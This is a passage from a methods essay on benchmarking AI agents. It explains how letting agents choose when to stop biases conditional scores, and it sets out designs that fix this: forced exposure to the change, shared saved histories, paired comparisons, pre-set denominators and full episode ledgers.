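| Unfinished answers (Deveci and colleagues) | The model and the length limit | Gains shrink by 1.5 to 3.5 points | Trained version stays ahead |
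| Runs that hit a call limit (Qi and colleagues) | The model and the call limit | Small | Two increases appear where there was no change |
| Declined questions (Epstein) | The model | Up 0 to 14.1 points | Kimi K2.6 rises four places |
| Mostly questions that all six models solved (Li and Huang) | The models tested | Down 3.9 to 5.9 points | None |
| Questions no model solved (Epstein) | The models tested | Up to about 1.4 points, partly from a repair | None possible among the old models |

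The size of the change depends mainly on how many answers are left out. When those answers would otherwise score zero, leaving out 5% of a model's answers multiplies its score by about 1.05, while leaving out all but 0.2% of Gemma-4's answers multiplied its score by 500.

A small difference in the share of episodes dropped for each model can reverse the ranking of closely matched models. In the Bazi test, Qwen gave no valid answer to 6.0% of questions, compared with 0.2% for GLM, and that difference was enough to reverse their order.

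## How can a benchmark test reasoning without letting the agent choose the sample?

The surest way is to design the test so that every episode counts, either by making every agent see the change or by starting every agent just after it. If agents must be free to stop when they like, evaluators can remove part of the bias by comparing two agents only on tasks where both became eligible. Careful reporting doesn't reduce the bias, but it lets readers see how large it could be.

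### Make every agent see the change

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a test that an agent cannot end before the changes it has to track. They tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent manages four files, each locked or unlocked, and must move the unlocked log files to an archive without touching a locked file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history. Until the seventh turn, the program ignores the command to end the episode, so every episode includes all three changes.

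The delayed exit is essential. Suppose the blicket machine changed its rule at action 20 instead of after *N* activations, but the agent could still answer at any time. This would be an improvement, because the agent's own last test could no longer cause the change. But an agent that answered at action 15 would never encounter the new rule, and one that answered at action 21 without testing again would still give the old answer. These cases would closely resemble the two excluded groups.

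Requiring a few more observations after the change isn't enough either, because most tests on the blicket machine don't reveal it. Only 10 of the 32 possible arrangements of five objects give different results under the two rules. Seven turn the machine on only under the old rule (A and B), and three only under the harder new one (C, D and E). An agent could run three more tests without trying any of these 10. The designers would have to require a test of at least one of them or make the change visible without a new test, for example by having the machine turn off while A and B are still on it.

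Fixed-turn protocols give every agent the same number of tests. *Failing to Falsify* uses 45-round games in which models get no feedback on their guesses and continue even after a correct one. In Wason's original experiment, by contrast, participants could announce a rule at any time and finished once they were right.

If the rule changes, the score would have to use the guess at a set round. Counting any correct guess, as that study does, would credit an agent that found the new rule and then abandoned it. Running a fixed number of rounds is also wasteful. When Qwen3-32B found the number rule in thinking mode, it needed about 11 rounds on average, so about 34 of the 45 rounds came after it had succeeded.

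### Start every agent from the same saved moment

Even if every agent sees the change, one may have tested everything by then and another almost nothing. Evaluators can remove this difference by giving every agent the same saved record of a partly completed episode.

Mouseli and Moayedi fixed the sample in advance by using 150 saved histories per model, in each of which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked. They made two versions of each history, identical except that one ended with an announcement that the file's lock had flipped. In 75 of the histories, the flip locked the file. Qwen3-8B wrongly tried to move the file in 31 of these when it had to act immediately, and in 21 when it could reason first. Both counts are out of the same 75 histories, so the comparison doesn't depend on how often the agent would have reached that point on its own in each condition.

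Even from a shared start, an agent can influence the denominator by attempting more or fewer moves. In another experiment with 400 saved prompts, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every file's state. With the table, the model checked files less often (18 times instead of 155) and moved them more often (148 times instead of 79). A smaller share of its attempted moves broke the rule, but the number of violations didn't fall. The score therefore has to divide by the number of starts, not the number of attempted moves.

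The content of the saved record also affects the results. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rule in 21 of 400 decisions if the record contained only commands and observations, but in 6 if the record also included the agent's earlier notes. In a comparison of Base and CG, notes written by one agent might help or mislead the other. A record without notes would be fairer, though less like a real episode.

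Evaluators can also reintroduce the bias when they choose which moments to save. One of Mouseli and Moayedi's filters excluded prompts if the original agent went on to act on the file in question, which cut the candidates for Qwen3-8B from 765 to 648. They note that comparisons within a pair stay fair but apply only to the selected prompts. For a later experiment, they chose histories using only what had happened before the agent acted.

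### A hidden-moderator test with two scores

Forced exposure and shared starts both take away the agent's decision to stop. In Run 08, this would have hidden the monitors' best-supported effect, the fall in exactly-N episodes. It would also have made agents continue episodes they chose to end. Their scores would then measure what they can do when forced to continue, which may differ from what they do when free to stop.

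A redesigned version of the test by Alderete and colleagues could measure the two skills separately:

| | Exploration part | Revision part |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A fresh machine | A saved log in which A and B work three times and then fail |
| Rule change | At a scheduled action in half the episodes, never in the other half | Already happened |
| When the agent answers | Whenever it likes | After 30 more actions |
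| Main score | Share of change episodes in which it sees a reading that the old rule can't explain | Share of all episodes in which it names the new rule |
| Control | The episodes with no change | The new rule in force from the start |

In the exploration part, an agent can safely check A and B one last time, because the change follows a schedule and the check can't cause it. An agent that answers before the change is scored as not having found it, even though its answer is right, so raw accuracy should appear beside this score. The episodes with no change penalize an agent that never stops looking. The schedule should vary between episodes but be the same for every agent, since a single switch point can favor one agent's habits, as a switch point of 5 did for Base.

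In the revision part, an efficient agent needs 10 actions. It adds C, D and E, which turns the machine on, then removes A and B, which leaves it on. It then removes C and puts it back, does the same with D, and removes E. The machine goes off whenever one of these is removed, so all three are necessary. A limit of 30 actions allows for a less efficient search. The saved log must be at least 10 steps long, or the rule-change monitor in CG+DB couldn't respond to the failure immediately.

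The control would show why agents fail. When Base named all five objects in Run 08, it may have struggled to narrow down any set of three, or it may have been reluctant to give up on A and B. If it failed just as often when C, D and E were the rule from the start, the problem would be narrowing down the set.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with 15 models and 24 tasks, such as booking a trip or fixing software. Each task had one version with the final information from the start and another in which a correction partway through led to the same final task. Without a correction, the models succeeded 129 times and failed 231 times. With one, 52 of those successes became failures and 20 of the failures became successes. Each model ran each version only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

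Because every episode counts in the revision part, an evaluator could detect a gap as large as the one between Base and CG with about 60 runs per agent, instead of about 100 in the original test. The exploration part and the control need their own runs, so the whole test might require more runs than the original.

### Compare only pairs in which both agents qualify

If agents must be free to stop, evaluators can run two agents on the same tasks and compare them only on the tasks that became eligible for both. Neither agent then gets an easier set of tasks.

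Mouseli and Moayedi made one comparison of this kind. Their agents also had to leave a fourth file, a report, locked at the end. This tested the agent only if the report had been unlocked at some point. Qwen3.5-9B ran 300 matched pairs of episodes, one with its earlier reasoning kept in the prompt and one without. In the 232 pairs where the report was unlocked at some point in both episodes, the model finished with it locked 13.8 percentage points more often when its reasoning was kept (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The researchers call this comparison descriptive because the agent's own commands partly determine whether the file is ever unlocked.

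The agent seems to have had little influence on eligibility here, though the caution is right in principle. The environment leaves the report locked throughout only if it starts locked (probability 0.5) and all three flips hit other files (0.75³). Without any influence from the agent, 1 − 0.5 × 0.75³ = 78.9% of episodes should therefore be eligible, and the observed rates were 77% to 79%. If eligibility had been independent between paired runs, only about 0.78² × 300 = 183 pairs would have qualified in both runs, not 232. These expected figures are calculated from the published design and rates. Evaluators can do the same check on other paired comparisons. If nearly all the episodes eligible in the run with fewer eligible episodes are also eligible in the other, the task probably determined most of the eligibility.

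Pairing would be harder on the blicket task. If Base and CG qualify independently of each other, both would qualify in only 39.6% of pairs, so an evaluator would need about 76 runs of each agent to get 30 usable pairs.

When models choose their words at random, an agent can qualify on a puzzle in one run and not in another, so an evaluator who uses pairing is selecting pairs of runs, not puzzles. This evens out the difficulty of the puzzles but not how each agent's runs became eligible. To read the result as a difference in general reasoning ability, the evaluator has to assume that each agent reasons about as well in its eligible runs as it would in its others. Running each puzzle several times would show how often each agent qualifies on it but wouldn't remove this assumption.

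Seeding the model as well doesn't guarantee identical runs. When Zhu and colleagues moved some work between rented computers, 11 episodes ran twice with the same seed. The three pairs run on one computer were identical, but all eight pairs run under different graphics driver versions differed. In five of those eight, the difference affected the score or whether the agent received the correction.

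### Fix the denominator before the results come in

In *ETA*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a language model controls a simulated robot arm. The system succeeded in 56 of 400 episodes (14.0%). Their protocol requires evaluators to fix the main denominator and the exclusion rules before they see any results. A missing simulator or the wrong task can make an episode invalid, but running out of time, calls or tokens counts as a failure. Timeouts made up 215 of the 344 failures, and excluding them would have raised the score to 56 of 185, or 30.3% (calculated from the published counts).

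Three episodes had incomplete records because their simulator sessions expired. Chen and colleagues had committed to counting all 400 episodes, so they kept these three as failures. They also report the score without them (56/397, or 14.1%), but only as a diagnostic.

Under the protocol, evaluators comparing two agents on the same task should discard both runs if a fault may have affected either one. Otherwise, a hard task could be excluded for one agent but still count against the other. This works best when faults occur at random. The simulator sessions expired after about 30 minutes, so slow runs were more likely to be affected. Discarding these pairs would tend to remove the tasks that took either agent longest.

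### Account for every episode

Zhu and colleagues check their results against a ledger of all 1,080 planned episodes. It separates ordinary failures from infrastructure faults, episodes that never started and conditions that don't apply to a task. If an episode still can't be scored after a rerun, they calculate the result twice, counting the episode first as a failure and then as a success. They never had to do this, but for the three lost robot episodes, this method would give an overall score between 56/400 (14.0%) and 59/400 (14.75%). All three came from a set of 100 long episodes with one success, where the range would be 1% to 4%.

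The ledger also includes episodes in which the agent never reached the event under test. The correction arrived in 329 of 360 episodes. Of the other 31, 16 were runs of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which completed no tasks in any condition, largely because the software often couldn't read its commands. Zhu and colleagues argue that counting only the episodes in which the correction arrived would leave "a different, self-selected group" for each model.

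A ledger for the blicket study would need right and wrong answers for every group, even the pre-switch one. This one, for CG+DB with 50 steps, is calculated from the published counts:

| CG+DB, 50 steps | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly-N | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning-eligible | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| All episodes | 18 | 7 | 25 |

A report should include both raw accuracy (18/25, or 72%) and reasoning-eligible accuracy (18/20, or 90%) alongside such a table. The table shows the one pre-switch failure, which can't be identified from either percentage.

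### When a conditional score is the right one

A conditional score works well for finding what goes wrong once an agent reaches a certain point. In another part of AGIBenchmark, agents in 310 of 360 episodes received an unclear reply from a tool about whether an operation, such as a refund, had gone through. In 235 of those 310, they neither checked the result nor successfully retried the operation. The other 50 episodes contained no unclear reply, so 310 is the right denominator for measuring how agents respond to one. But the resulting rate would be a poor basis for ranking the 15 models, because they didn't all receive an unclear reply equally often.

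Conditional scores are also fair for comparisons when eligibility is settled before the agents start to behave differently. The number of objects in a puzzle qualifies, as does anything in a shared saved history. CG and CG+DB work the same way until a monitor fires, so an evaluator could also select episodes by early events in a run, provided they happened before the first step at which a monitor could fire. The reasoning-eligible condition is usually settled too late, because a monitor may already have changed what the agent does.

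Readers of a conditional score can ask:

1. Could anything the agent did change whether an episode counted?
2. How many episodes did each agent start, and how many of them counted?
3. How many of the excluded episodes were right, wrong or impossible to score?
4. Does the ranking stay the same on raw accuracy, and when the excluded episodes count as failures?
5. Did the agents attempt the same tasks, and how many were eligible for both?
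6. Did the evaluators choose the rule before they saw the results?
7. Does the conclusion concern one agent's errors, or does it say that one agent is better than another?
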